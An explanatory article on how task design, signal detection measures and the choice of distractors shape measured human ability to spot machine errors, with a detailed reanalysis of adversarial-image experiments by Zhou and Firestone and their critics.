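# How experimental task design affects measured human detection of machine errors

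## What is measured when people are asked to spot a machine's mistakes?

Human detection of machine errors is a person's ability to tell that a computer system's output, such as a diagnosis, a translation, a price estimate or an answer to a question, is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists measure it by showing participants a set of outputs, some right and some wrong, and counting how many they judge correctly. The results matter in practice because the European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight of high-risk systems, and overseers who cannot see errors provide little protection. Published scores differ widely, with people catching four errors in five in some experiments and one in four in others. Some of that gap comes from differences between machines and between people, and a good deal from how the experimenters designed their trials.

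Take an experiment on apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 1,250 people to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, most of them with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants could see the model's workings, a formula that added so many dollars per bathroom and per square foot. Others had a black box that returned a price. (The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, which made four groups, and a fifth group had no model at all.)

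For each apartment, participants first guessed the model's price, then saw it and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's price best, by a clear margin. The last apartment was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms, which the model priced too high because its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people with the black box did, giving estimates closer to the model's price. The half of the study that could see a formula included the two-feature group, which had been best at predicting the model's prices.

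The study measured "detection of mistakes" in dollars, as the distance between the participant's estimate and the model's. A participant who noticed the three bathrooms but didn't know how much to lower the price would therefore count as having missed the error. Two follow-up experiments suggest that participants nonetheless failed mainly at noticing. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price every apartment before they saw the model, those with a visible formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out the peculiar apartments, the difference between participants who saw the formula and those given a black box essentially disappeared.

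### The tasks behind the name

Studies use "error detection" for at least five different tasks. The simplest is the single-output judgement, in which the participant decides whether one output is right. In a forced choice, the participant sees several outputs and must pick the right one, so someone who doubts them all can still answer correctly by picking the least doubtful. The more alternatives there are, the lower the score expected from guessing. In a prediction task, the participant says what the machine will answer. Locating an error means pointing to the fault inside the output, and correcting it means supplying something better.

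People can score well on one measure of error detection and poorly on another. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched an agent pursue goals in two puzzle worlds and then said whether it had made a mistake. When it had, 81% noticed in one world and 70% in the other, and nobody reported a mistake when there was none. But participants accurately identified mistakes in the agent's actions only 20% of the time, and some could not remember enough to describe what had gone wrong.

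The reverse also happens, at least when the checkers are themselves machines, which can locate an error yet fail to tell the faulty text from a clean one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without, and examined the pairs where a model had called both notes wrong. On one test set, the evidence that the models cited in the faulty note overlapped with the true error sentence 69% of the time, against 12.6% for picking at random. Correcting an error is also separable from locating it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) builds on an earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues that language models can correct an error once told where it is but cannot reliably find it themselves. People may well fail in different places, so these two results are better read as proof that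 the tasks are separable than as a guide to human checkers.

Prediction is the task that readers most easily mistake for detection, because both seem to show that a person "understands" the machine. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. An explanation may help a person predict how a language model will answer an altered question without making them better at judging whether the answer on the screen is correct, which is the decision users face.

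A person can notice an error without acting on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found no settled way of measuring this. Under the definition they adopt, participants must tell correct advice from incorrect and then act on the difference, and they can fail at either step. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make a similar division for people at work, where an overseer needs to know that something is going wrong and also needs the power to change it. A factory worker with a broken stop button, for example, may detect every fault but be unable to stop the machine.

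### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out for psychologists in a 1966 book, is a standard method for scoring judgements of single outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The "signal" is whatever the checker is supposed to find, in this case a wrong output.

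Each trial can end in one of four ways. If the output is wrong, the checker either flags it as wrong (a hit) or accepts it (a miss). If the output is right, the checker either flags it as wrong (a false alarm) or accepts it (a correct acceptance). The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the checker flags. The miss rate is then 1 − H, and the correct-acceptance rate is 1 − F.

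In this theory, every output gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as a sum that looks off or a date that doesn't match what they remember. Correct outputs vary in how suspicious they look, and a histogram of their suspiciousness would form a bell curve. Wrong outputs form a second bell curve, further up the scale because they look more suspicious on average. The curves overlap because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The checker chooses a cut-off and calls every output above it "wrong".

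That picture has two independent parts. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the checker cannot tell correct items from errors. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. A cautious checker sets it low and flags more items than a trusting checker, who sets it high. Lowering the cut-off increases both hits and false alarms but does not change sensitivity.

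To get both from H and F, one needs the function z, which converts a proportion into a normal score: the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the peak of the right-output curve at 0, the peak of the wrong-output curve at d′ and the cut-off at k. A share F of the right outputs lies above k, so k = −z(F). A share H of the wrong outputs lies above the same k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Put the first equation into the second and it follows that

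d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two peaks, k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A checker with a negative c readily says "wrong", while one with a positive c needs a lot of evidence first. These tendencies are usually called liberal and conservative, as in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025). Some studies instead report β, which is the likelihood of the evidence at the cut-off if the output is wrong, divided by its likelihood if the output is right. In this model, β equals e raised to the power c × d′.

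Suppose that three checkers see the same 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones. Checker A flags 80 of the wrong outputs and 30 of the right ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, A's d′ is about 1.37, which is decent sensitivity, and A's c is about −0.16, which is a slight lean towards flagging.

| Checker | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
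| A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| C | 38 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 66.5% | 1.34 | 0.98 |

B is worse than A at telling errors from correct items, but catches more errors because B flags most items. B would therefore look like the better checker in any study that reported only the share of errors caught.

Something close to this happens with real people. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to the spotting of deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's first judgement and the advice was wrong, people turned it down 80% of the time. That is A's hit rate exactly, and on its own it sounds like healthy scepticism. But when the contradicting advice was right, they took it only 34% of the time, which means that they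 turned down 66% of good advice as well. From those two rates d′ comes to about 0.43, less than a third of A's. Mostly they were sticking to their first answer. (Berger and colleagues label things the other way round and count accepting correct advice as the hit. The swap reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ as it was.)

### Why percent correct is not enough

Checkers B and C in the table have nearly the same percent correct, so that score alone doesn't show how much they differ. C is almost as sensitive as A but hardly ever says "wrong". B says it constantly and is worse at telling errors from correct output. C might improve just by saying "wrong" on weaker evidence, but B needs better information or more skill.

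Percent correct also depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%. Checker A, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, would score only 71% on that set. Real checkers may also shift their criterion when errors are rare. Zhu and colleagues use a balanced score that gives wrong answers, as a group, the same weight as right ones, so accepting everything earns only 50%. This score adjusts for the share of errors but not for the checker's criterion, since B and C earned their near-identical scores on a set that was already balanced.

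A change in the criterion can leave accuracy unchanged. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw a prose explanation of it. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but people given explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The effect was modest and looks mostly like a shift in the criterion, with the gains on correct predictions offsetting the losses on incorrect ones. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have reduced sensitivity.

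Reporting separate rates for right and wrong outputs lets readers correct much of this afterwards. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers from GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions, eight of them right and seven containing an error that the experimenters had inserted. When the answers were short, participants accepted about 72% of the right ones and about 76% of the wrong ones, so their apparent skill with short, correct answers was just willingness to accept. The study's estimates convert to a d′ of roughly −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones, with a positive criterion (a lean towards accepting) at every length. It is unclear whether medium length really helps, because seven wrong answers spread over three lengths leave little more than two for each, the margins of error are wide, and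 the medium-length errors may simply have been easier to spot.

The same objection applies to accuracy figures for the machine. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave volunteers three simulated assistants for a task in which they judged from video whether a blood vessel was flowing or stalled. All three assistants were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could more easily spot the mistakes of an assistant that erred by calling flowing vessels stalled, and their own accuracy went up when they worked with it. A description of an experiment is therefore incomplete if it gives the machine's accuracy but not the kinds of mistakes it made.

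### What the model takes for granted

The formulas for d′ and c rest on what *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls the basic equal-variance Gaussian model. The model assumes that the evidence from each kind of output follows a normal curve, that both curves are equally wide, and that the checker's cut-off stays the same throughout the session.

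The assumption most likely to fail here is that the two curves are equally wide. Some machine errors are obvious and others are invisible to anyone without the reference answer, so the curve for wrong outputs may well be wider. Suppose it is one and a half times as wide, with its peak 1.5 units above the other. A checker whose cut-off sits at the peak of the right-output curve flags 84% of the wrong outputs and 50% of the right ones, for a d′ of 1.0. If the same checker moves the cut-off up to the other peak, the rates fall to 50% and about 7%, and d′ rises to 1.5, even though the checker's ability has not changed and d′ is supposed to be independent of the cut-off.

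Researchers cannot tell from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates whether the two curves differ in width. They need several pairs, usually from confidence ratings, to estimate the widths. They can then use a variant of d′ called d_a, which divides the distance between the peaks by a kind of average of the two widths. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of memory rather than error-checking, plots d′ and d_a side by side for this reason. Another index, A′, does not assume normal curves, but it is calculated from the same two rates and so cannot be used to estimate the widths either.

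If a checker flags every wrong output, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so d′ has no finite value. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a count to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to the number of trials of each kind. These corrections are harmless in large, balanced sets but can mislead in small, unbalanced ones. For example, someone who accepts 10 wrong outputs and 90 right ones without looking at any of them gets a d′ of about 0.85 under the half-count rule.

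Pooling answers across people also distorts d′. If two checkers both have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (50% hits, 2% false alarms) and the other lenient (98% hits, 50% false alarms), their pooled rates are 74% hits and 26% false alarms, which give a d′ of only about 1.3. The d′ of 0.43 for the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues was calculated from pooled rates, so the typical participant was probably somewhat better at telling good advice from bad than that figure suggests.

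## Does offering more alternatives make people look worse?

Offering more alternatives lowers people's scores, and the drop can be steep even when their ability has not changed. Under the usual theory, someone who picks the right answer out of two 76% of the time would pick it out of 48 only 13% of the time. Part of the drop comes from guessing, which is right half the time with two alternatives and about 2% of the time with 48. The rest occurs because people choose correctly only when the right answer seems better to them than every wrong one, and the more wrong answers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will seem better.

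### The score with m alternatives

The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) doesn't work for a forced-choice task, which yields neither a hit rate (H) nor a false-alarm rate (F). Signal detection theory still applies to such tasks, and *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) describes it as the standard method for them in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli.

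The theory supposes that each alternative gives the participant some amount of evidence, and that the participant picks whichever has the most. Evidence for a wrong alternative follows a bell curve centred on 0, and evidence for the right one follows a curve of the same width centred on d′. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the chance of a correct pick among m alternatives as

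P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here x is the amount of evidence the right alternative produces on one trial. The symbol φ stands for the height of the standard bell curve, so φ(x − d′) is how likely the right alternative is to produce that amount. Φ(x) is the area under the standard curve to the left of x, which is the chance that one wrong alternative produces less evidence than x. The participant chooses correctly only if all m − 1 wrong alternatives produce less evidence than x. If they vary independently, the chance of that is Φ(x) raised to the power m − 1. The integral multiplies this chance by φ(x − d′) and adds up the products over all values of x.

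With two alternatives the formula becomes much simpler. The participant is right whenever the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence for the wrong one is above zero. That difference also follows a bell curve, with its peak at d′ and a standard deviation of √2 (the variances of the two curves add up to 2). So

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

For a d′ of 1, this is Φ(0.707), or 76%. The table gives the scores for the same d′ in other formats. The first row is for a checker who judges single outputs with no bias towards "right" or "wrong", and so flags 69% of the wrong outputs and accepts 69% of the right ones.

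| Task | Chance level | Score when d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-output judgement, no lean | 50% | 69% |
| 2 alternatives | 50% | 76.0% |
| 4 alternatives | 25% | 55.2% |
| 8 alternatives | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| 48 alternatives | 2.1% | 13.3% |

Green and Dai point out that the right answer is in effect competing with a single rival, the strongest of the wrong ones. They fitted constants that make the formula easy to approximate, and the constants also show how the rival grows. With eight alternatives, the strongest of the seven wrong ones sits about 1.35 units above an average wrong answer. With 64 alternatives it sits about 2.33 units above. An answer whose own lead is 1 will usually lose to either, and lose more often to the stronger rival. (The approximation for eight alternatives is Φ((d′ − 1.346)/1.182), which reproduces the 38.5% in the table.)

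Subtracting the chance level from each score does not make the formats comparable. The forced-choice scores in the table exceed chance by 26, 30, 26 and 11 percentage points, even though the imagined participant is equally able in all four formats. Dividing by chance does not make them comparable either, because the score is one and a half times chance with two alternatives and more than six times chance with 48.

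The traditional correction for guessing on exams assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly. On that assumption, someone who scores 76% with two alternatives knows 52% of the answers and guesses the other 48%, getting half of those right. The same person would then score 53% with 48 alternatives, four times what signal detection theory predicts. An experiment on touch contradicts this assumption. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, six people tried to pick out a barely detectable stimulus from three alternatives, and then made a second choice. If a wrong first choice meant that they had felt nothing, they would be guessing between the remaining two, and about 466 of 932 second choices would be correct, but 536 were. People who pick the wrong answer often have some evidence for the right one, as signal detection theory predicts.

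The same problem arises in eye clinics. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a tablet-based test of depth vision, defines a patient's threshold as the amount of depth needed to get 75% right. Patients choose among four alternatives, but an earlier study used two, so the researchers corrected for the difference before comparing thresholds. The correction is large, because getting 75% right requires a d′ of 0.95 with two alternatives and 1.68 with four, according to the tables in Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*.

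### Guessing what a classifier saw

Two well-known results on image classifiers show how much scores for similar ability can differ. A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a classifier confidently labels it as a familiar object, such as when it calls a set of oriented lines a baseball. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label that a neural network called AlexNet had given to each of 48 fooling images. Other researchers had made these images with an evolutionary algorithm to fool AlexNet.

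Zhou and Firestone's (2018) preprint of the same title includes the instructions participants received. The experimenters told them that a machine for naming pictures sometimes "gives surprising answers", that the pictures in the study had produced such answers, and that their job was to guess the machine's answers. Each participant saw every image once. All were online workers, and the researchers excluded those who quit early or whose typical response took less than a second.

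In Experiment 1, 185 people chose between the machine's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. In Experiment 3a, another 161 people saw the same images with all 48 labels on the screen. In Experiment 3b, 174 people were also offered 48 labels, but they answered the question "What is this?" and did not have to think about a machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and reported the average scores. With two labels, people chose the machine's label 74.18% of the time. With 48 labels, they chose it 10.12% of the time in Experiment 3a and 9.96% in Experiment 3b, where guessing would give 2.08%. Those averages alone might suggest that people can anticipate the machine when the test is easy but mostly cannot when it is hard.

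Converting both scores to d′ gives a different impression. The two-alternative formula, turned round, says that d′ is √2 times z(P). Since z(0.7418) is 0.649, Experiment 1 implies a d′ of about 0.92. Putting 0.92 into the general formula with m = 48 predicts a score of about 11.7%, and the participants in Experiment 3a scored 10.12%. In the other direction, 10.12% with 48 labels implies a d′ of about 0.82, which would have earned 72% with two labels. So nearly all of the fall from 74% to 10% comes from the format, and the two groups had nearly the same sensitivity. (These conversions are new calculations from the published averages, and neither research team reported them.)

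The know-or-guess correction fails badly on the same data. It converts a score of 74.18% into 48% of the images recognised outright, and therefore predicts a score of 49% with 48 labels.

The close match between 11.7% and 10.12% is partly luck, though. Zhou and Firestone's margin of error for Experiment 1 runs from 72.9% to 75.5%, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.86 and 0.98, so 0.82 is slightly below that range. The conversion also wrongly treats all 48 images as equally hard. When Dujmović and colleagues analyzed Experiment 3b image by image, they found that only one image, a pattern that looks very much like a chain-link fence, led most people to choose the machine's label. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 images.

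A mixture of easy and hard images matters because easy images raise the average more when there are many labels. If a quarter of the images had a d′ of 2 and the rest a d′ of 0.67, the average would still be 74% with two labels but about 17% with 48. The real participants scored about seven points lower than that with 48 labels. They may have done somewhat worse than the change of format alone would explain, perhaps because few people read 48 labels carefully for each of 48 pictures. Even so, the format would account for most of the fall from 74%.

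The same conversion can reverse the order of two results. Zhou and Firestone also asked people which of eight images resembling television static matched a given label. In another experiment, people saw computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a classifier labeled a power drill, and chose between two labels. The table compares these with the experiments that used 48 fooling images. The average agreement comes from Dujmović and colleagues, and the share of people above chance comes from Zhou and Firestone. The last column is a new calculation.

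| Experiment | Alternatives | Average agreement | People above chance | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fooling images | 2 | 74.18% | 98% | 0.92 |
| 3a: fooling images | 48 | 10.12% | 88% | 0.82 |
| 3b: "What is this?" | 48 | 9.96% | 90% | 0.81 |
| 4: television static | 8 | 28.97% | 81% | 0.69 |
| 7: textured objects | 2 | 59.55% | 83% | 0.34 |

Participants agreed with the machine about twice as often on the textured objects as on the static images, but their implied sensitivity was twice as high for the static images. That sensitivity, 0.69, should be treated with some caution because all eight static images stayed on the screen from trial to trial. Participants could rule out images they had already used, and their scores did rise over the trials.

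The formula also assumes that participants have no favourite answer. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise heavily simplified sounds, notes that such preferences can distort d′ in tasks with several alternatives, and uses an extended model that also estimates these biases. The fooling-image experiments placed labels in random positions, so a preference for the top-left button would have little effect, but a preference for a particular label is harder to rule out. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, found a clear case in another of the experiments, in which people guessed how a classifier had misread handwritten digits. Participants chose "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever the classifier's answer.

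### Counting people or averaging scores

Zhou and Firestone gave the average score for Experiment 1 but not for Experiment 3a. For Experiment 3a, they reported that 88% of participants chose the machine's label at above-chance rates, and they took this as evidence that people and the machine generally agree even with dozens of labels on offer. They counted participants because raw accuracy depends on attention, motivation and time spent looking at an image, so a bored participant lowers the average for reasons unrelated to human vision.

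Dujmović and colleagues replied that the count sets a very low bar for agreement. Someone who guesses on 48 images with 48 labels will match the machine once on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as above chance. The count also included half of the people with exactly one match. The same critics had already pointed out in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019) that a participant could disagree with the machine on 46 of the 48 images and still count as agreeing with it.

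This criterion was lenient. If participants guessed at random, 37.2% of them would match the machine exactly once, and about 26% would match it twice or more. The criterion counts half of the first group and all of the second, so about 45% of participants would pass by guessing. Of the 335 actual participants in Experiments 3a and 3b, none agreed with the machine on at least half of the images.

Both descriptions of the data are accurate, but they are useful for different questions. The count of people is good for showing that an effect exists and is widespread. A result of 88% is so far above 45% that neither luck nor a few unusually gifted participants can explain it. But the count is a poor measure of the effect's size, because it gets close to its maximum while ability is still weak. If every participant had only a one-in-ten chance of matching the machine on each image, about 98% of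 them would pass, compared with 100% if every participant matched on every image.

The share of people who score above chance also depends on how many trials each person does. More people scored above chance on the textured objects (83%) than on the television static (81%), although the implied sensitivity was half as high for the objects. Each participant saw 53 objects but only eight static images, and a weak tendency shows up more reliably over more trials.

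The blog post applied a stricter rule, counting only people whose score was above chance by more than a 95% margin of error, which in Experiment 3a takes four matches. Under that rule, 47.4% of participants passed, compared with about 2% of people guessing at random. The effect remains, but for roughly half of the participants there was too little evidence to say that they could anticipate the machine at all. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the post's code seems to include the fast clickers whom Zhou and Firestone excluded.

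Average agreement shows the size of an effect and is the natural measure for comparing two conditions with the same number of labels. When the number of labels differs, it misleads in the opposite direction from the count of people above chance. When the number of labels rose from two to 48, the share of people above chance fell only from 98% to 88%, which makes human performance look robust. Average agreement fell from 74% to 10%, which makes performance look as if it collapsed. The implied d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

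The observation that no participant agreed with the machine on as many as half the images has the same weakness. With 48 labels, agreeing that often requires a d′ of about 2.2, which would produce a score of 94% with two labels. Falling short of half therefore doesn't show that a participant was mostly guessing.

The two teams also disagreed over how to summarise the images. Zhou and Firestone reported that the machine's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, against about 10% by chance. Dujmović and colleagues reported that the machine's label was not the most popular choice for 75% of the images, and that it ranked ninth on average. Blind guessing would put it around the middle of the 48 labels. These results suggest that people can usually narrow the labels down to a plausible group but have trouble choosing within it.

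The experiments were meant to test whether human and machine vision work alike, and the critics have the stronger argument on that question. AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its label with 1,000 to choose from. People with a d′ of 0.92 would pick that label out of 1,000 about 1.4% of the time, even if the additional labels were no more tempting than the original ones. Converting the scores to a common scale shows that people didn't get much worse between Experiment 1 and Experiment 3a, but not that they were ever close to the classifier.

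### Predicting errors without detecting any

Zhou and Firestone measured how well people could predict the machine's labels, so none of these figures is a detection rate. The machine had got every image in the experiments wrong, and the participants who had to guess its labels knew this from the instructions. With no correct outputs in the set, nobody could raise a false alarm, and a person who called every image an error would have been right every time. The d′ of 0.92 measures how much more the machine's label appealed to participants than a random one did, not how well they could tell wrong outputs from right ones.

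People who are good at guessing the machine's answer could even be poor at detecting its errors. In Experiment 3b, people said what they thought the picture was, and they matched the machine about as often as people in Experiment 3a, who were trying to guess its answer. Someone who sees a pattern as a chain-link fence would have no reason to object when a classifier labels it one. If the pattern looks nothing like the label to them, they will do badly at predicting the label but will probably reject it at once.

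Forced choice hides this difference because it has no option for "none of these". In their preprint, Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as though it is one. Someone may choose "baseball" over "bagel" for a pattern of red cross-hatching because it fits better, and still be quite sure the picture does not show a baseball. To find out whether people can catch the classifier's errors, an experimenter would have to mix fooling images with photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, show one label with each, and ask whether the label was right.

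## How much does the choice of wrong alternatives matter?

The choice of wrong alternatives (distractors) can matter more than their number. In the fooling-image experiments, increasing the number of labels from two to 48 lowered the implied d′ only from 0.92 to 0.82. Replacing easy distractors with tempting ones, while keeping the number of labels fixed, lowered d′ by more than half in one experiment and by more than four-fifths in another.

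Zhou and Firestone ran the milder version themselves because they worried that people might be matching images to labels on superficial grounds. For an orange-yellow blob, someone may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because bagels are orange-yellow. In their Experiment 2, 181 people saw the same 48 images as before, but the wrong label was now the label AlexNet ranked second. For the blob, the wrong label was "pretzel", which is also round and golden.

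In the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues, average agreement fell from 74.18% to 61.59%, which implies a drop in d′ from 0.92 to 0.42. The share of images on which people tended to agree with the machine fell from 94% to 71%, while the share of participants who scored above chance fell only from 98% to 91%.

Zhou and Firestone took both the score and the drop as support for their view. People still preferred AlexNet's first choice, which suggested that they were doing more than matching colours. The drop suggested that AlexNet's second choice also made some sense to people, as it would if humans and machines ranked labels in a similar order. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the second choice was a weak test. AlexNet was nearly certain of its first choice, so all the other labels together shared less than 1% of its confidence, and the highest-ranked of them isn't necessarily the one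 people find hardest to reject.

### Volcano, lighter, missile or table lamp

In their own Experiment 1, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, each with four labels, one of which was AlexNet's. For half of the participants, the other three labels were drawn at random on each trial from the labels of the 48 images. For the other half, the researchers had chosen three labels by eye from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which AlexNet was trained. They picked labels that seemed to share a visible feature with the image but avoided those too close in meaning to AlexNet's answer, so the alternatives to "baseball" included "parallel bars" but not "basketball".

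One of the images contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labelled it "volcano". A participant with random distractors might have had to choose between "volcano", "penguin", "baseball" and "computer keyboard". Lava is orange and the other three things usually aren't, so noticing the colour was enough to pick "volcano". Participants with the hand-picked distractors chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". All four can give off an orange glow, so colour didn't help, and participants needed to find something in the curve that suited a volcano better than a flame or a lamp.

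The group with random distractors agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. The group with competitive distractors agreed 28.5% of the time, which was slightly but statistically significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. The d′ values in the table are new calculations from the published averages.

| Experiment | Distractors | Labels | Average agreement | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, 1 | Random | 2 | 74.18% | 0.92 |
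| Zhou and Firestone, 2 | AlexNet's second choice | 2 | 61.59% | 0.42 |
| Dujmović and colleagues, 1 | Random | 4 | 49.8% | 0.83 |
| Dujmović and colleagues, 1 | Sharing a visible feature | 4 | 28.5% | 0.13 |

A d′ of 0.13 would earn about 54% in a two-label test, so the hand-picked labels were harder to reject than AlexNet's second choices. (The comparison is rough, because only ten of the 48 images were in both experiments.)

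A d′ from a forced choice depends on the distractors as well as on the participants' ability, which it is supposed to measure. The formula for several alternatives corrects for the number of distractors but not for how tempting they are, because it sets the average distractor at zero whatever the labels are. This is why d′ could differ between the two groups of 100 people, who were presumably equally able. If both groups found "volcano" equally apt, then the hand-picked labels seemed about 0.7 units more apt than the random ones, and the two values of d′ are measured from different zero points.

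### Recognition and elimination

Participants with random distractors scored 49.8% on average, but that average doesn't show how they chose their answers. Someone who rules out two of the four labels by colour and guesses between the other two will be right 50% of the time. Someone who recognises a third of the images and guesses blindly at the rest will also be right 50% of the time (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2).

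Changing the distractors helps to separate recognition from elimination. A person who recognises a volcano will still pick "volcano" when the alternatives are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, but a person eliminating labels by colour can't rule any of them out. If participants either recognised an image or guessed blindly, the score of 28.5% would mean that they recognised fewer than 5% of the images, so most of the 49.8% probably came from elimination. Asking for a second choice, as in the experiment on touch, would have been another way to test this. After a wrong first choice, someone who had narrowed four labels to two will always get the second right, but a blind guesser will get it right only a third of the time.

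Dujmović and colleagues think the agreement in Zhou and Firestone's experiments had two sources. A few images, such as the chain-link fence, looked like their label. For others, people could discard labels that plainly didn't fit, such as "monarch butterfly" for the image AlexNet called a projector.

This account can produce the published scores. Suppose that people recognise three of the 48 images outright. For each of the other 45, they can rule out any given wrong label 45% of the time, and they guess among the labels that are left. They would then score 74% with two labels and 10% with 48, as the participants did. The same assumptions give 47% for four random labels, not far from the reported 49.8%. This doesn't prove that people were eliminating labels, because two adjustable numbers can be made to fit two results. Signal detection theory does nearly as well with one adjustable number.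 We can't tell from the averages alone whether people had a graded impression of every label or just a crude sense of which ones to exclude.

A more direct test of elimination comes from research on what individual units inside a vision model respond to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then asked them to pick which of two new images strongly activated the unit. People were right about 80% of the time for most of the models, which seems to show that they understood the units well.

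Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the models, replacing the nine strongly activating images with nine from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because the images that barely activated the unit still gave them a clue. If those images all show corn, for instance, and one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can infer that the answer is the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

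Colin and colleagues point out that this bonus differed between the models and could change their order. In the original study, ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with scores of 83% and 80%. But ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, by about 26 points to 23, when each model is measured from the score people could get without the useful examples. This reversal is uncertain, because the margins of error on the two new baselines alone cover most of that gap. The baselines are more certain, at least for ResNet-50, where the margin of error runs from 58.1% to 62.0%.

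Colin and colleagues dropped distractors for their main study, which included newer models such as DINOv3 and CLIP. Participants either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected to find the feature or described the feature in their own words, so they had no wrong answers to eliminate. Both tasks create a new scoring problem, because someone has to decide how close a click or description must be to count as correct.

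A forced choice can also reveal a preference when every option is wrong. In one part of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people had to choose between two incorrect labels for a picture shown only briefly. Some pictures had been altered slightly to push classifiers towards one of the labels, and people also chose that label more often. This is good evidence that the alteration affected human perception, but not that anyone mistook the picture for what the label named.

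### Easy images and hard ones

Choosing different images can move the score as much as choosing different distractors. The original set of fooling images had five for each category, and Zhou and Firestone used one of the five. In Experiment 2, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the category (a penguin, say) and which looked least like it. They then showed the best image from each of ten categories to one group of 100 people and the worst image from each to another group. Both groups chose from four labels, with random distractors. AlexNet classified both sets of images with equal confidence.

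People with the best images scored far above chance, and people with the worst images scored clearly below it, by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores. Blind guessing doesn't produce scores like that, so the participants must have been using something they could see that led them away from AlexNet's label. Elimination can lead people away from the machine's answer as well as toward it. Because the researchers had selected images for their resemblance to the category, the gap shows how much selection can change scores, not how people would score on a typical image.

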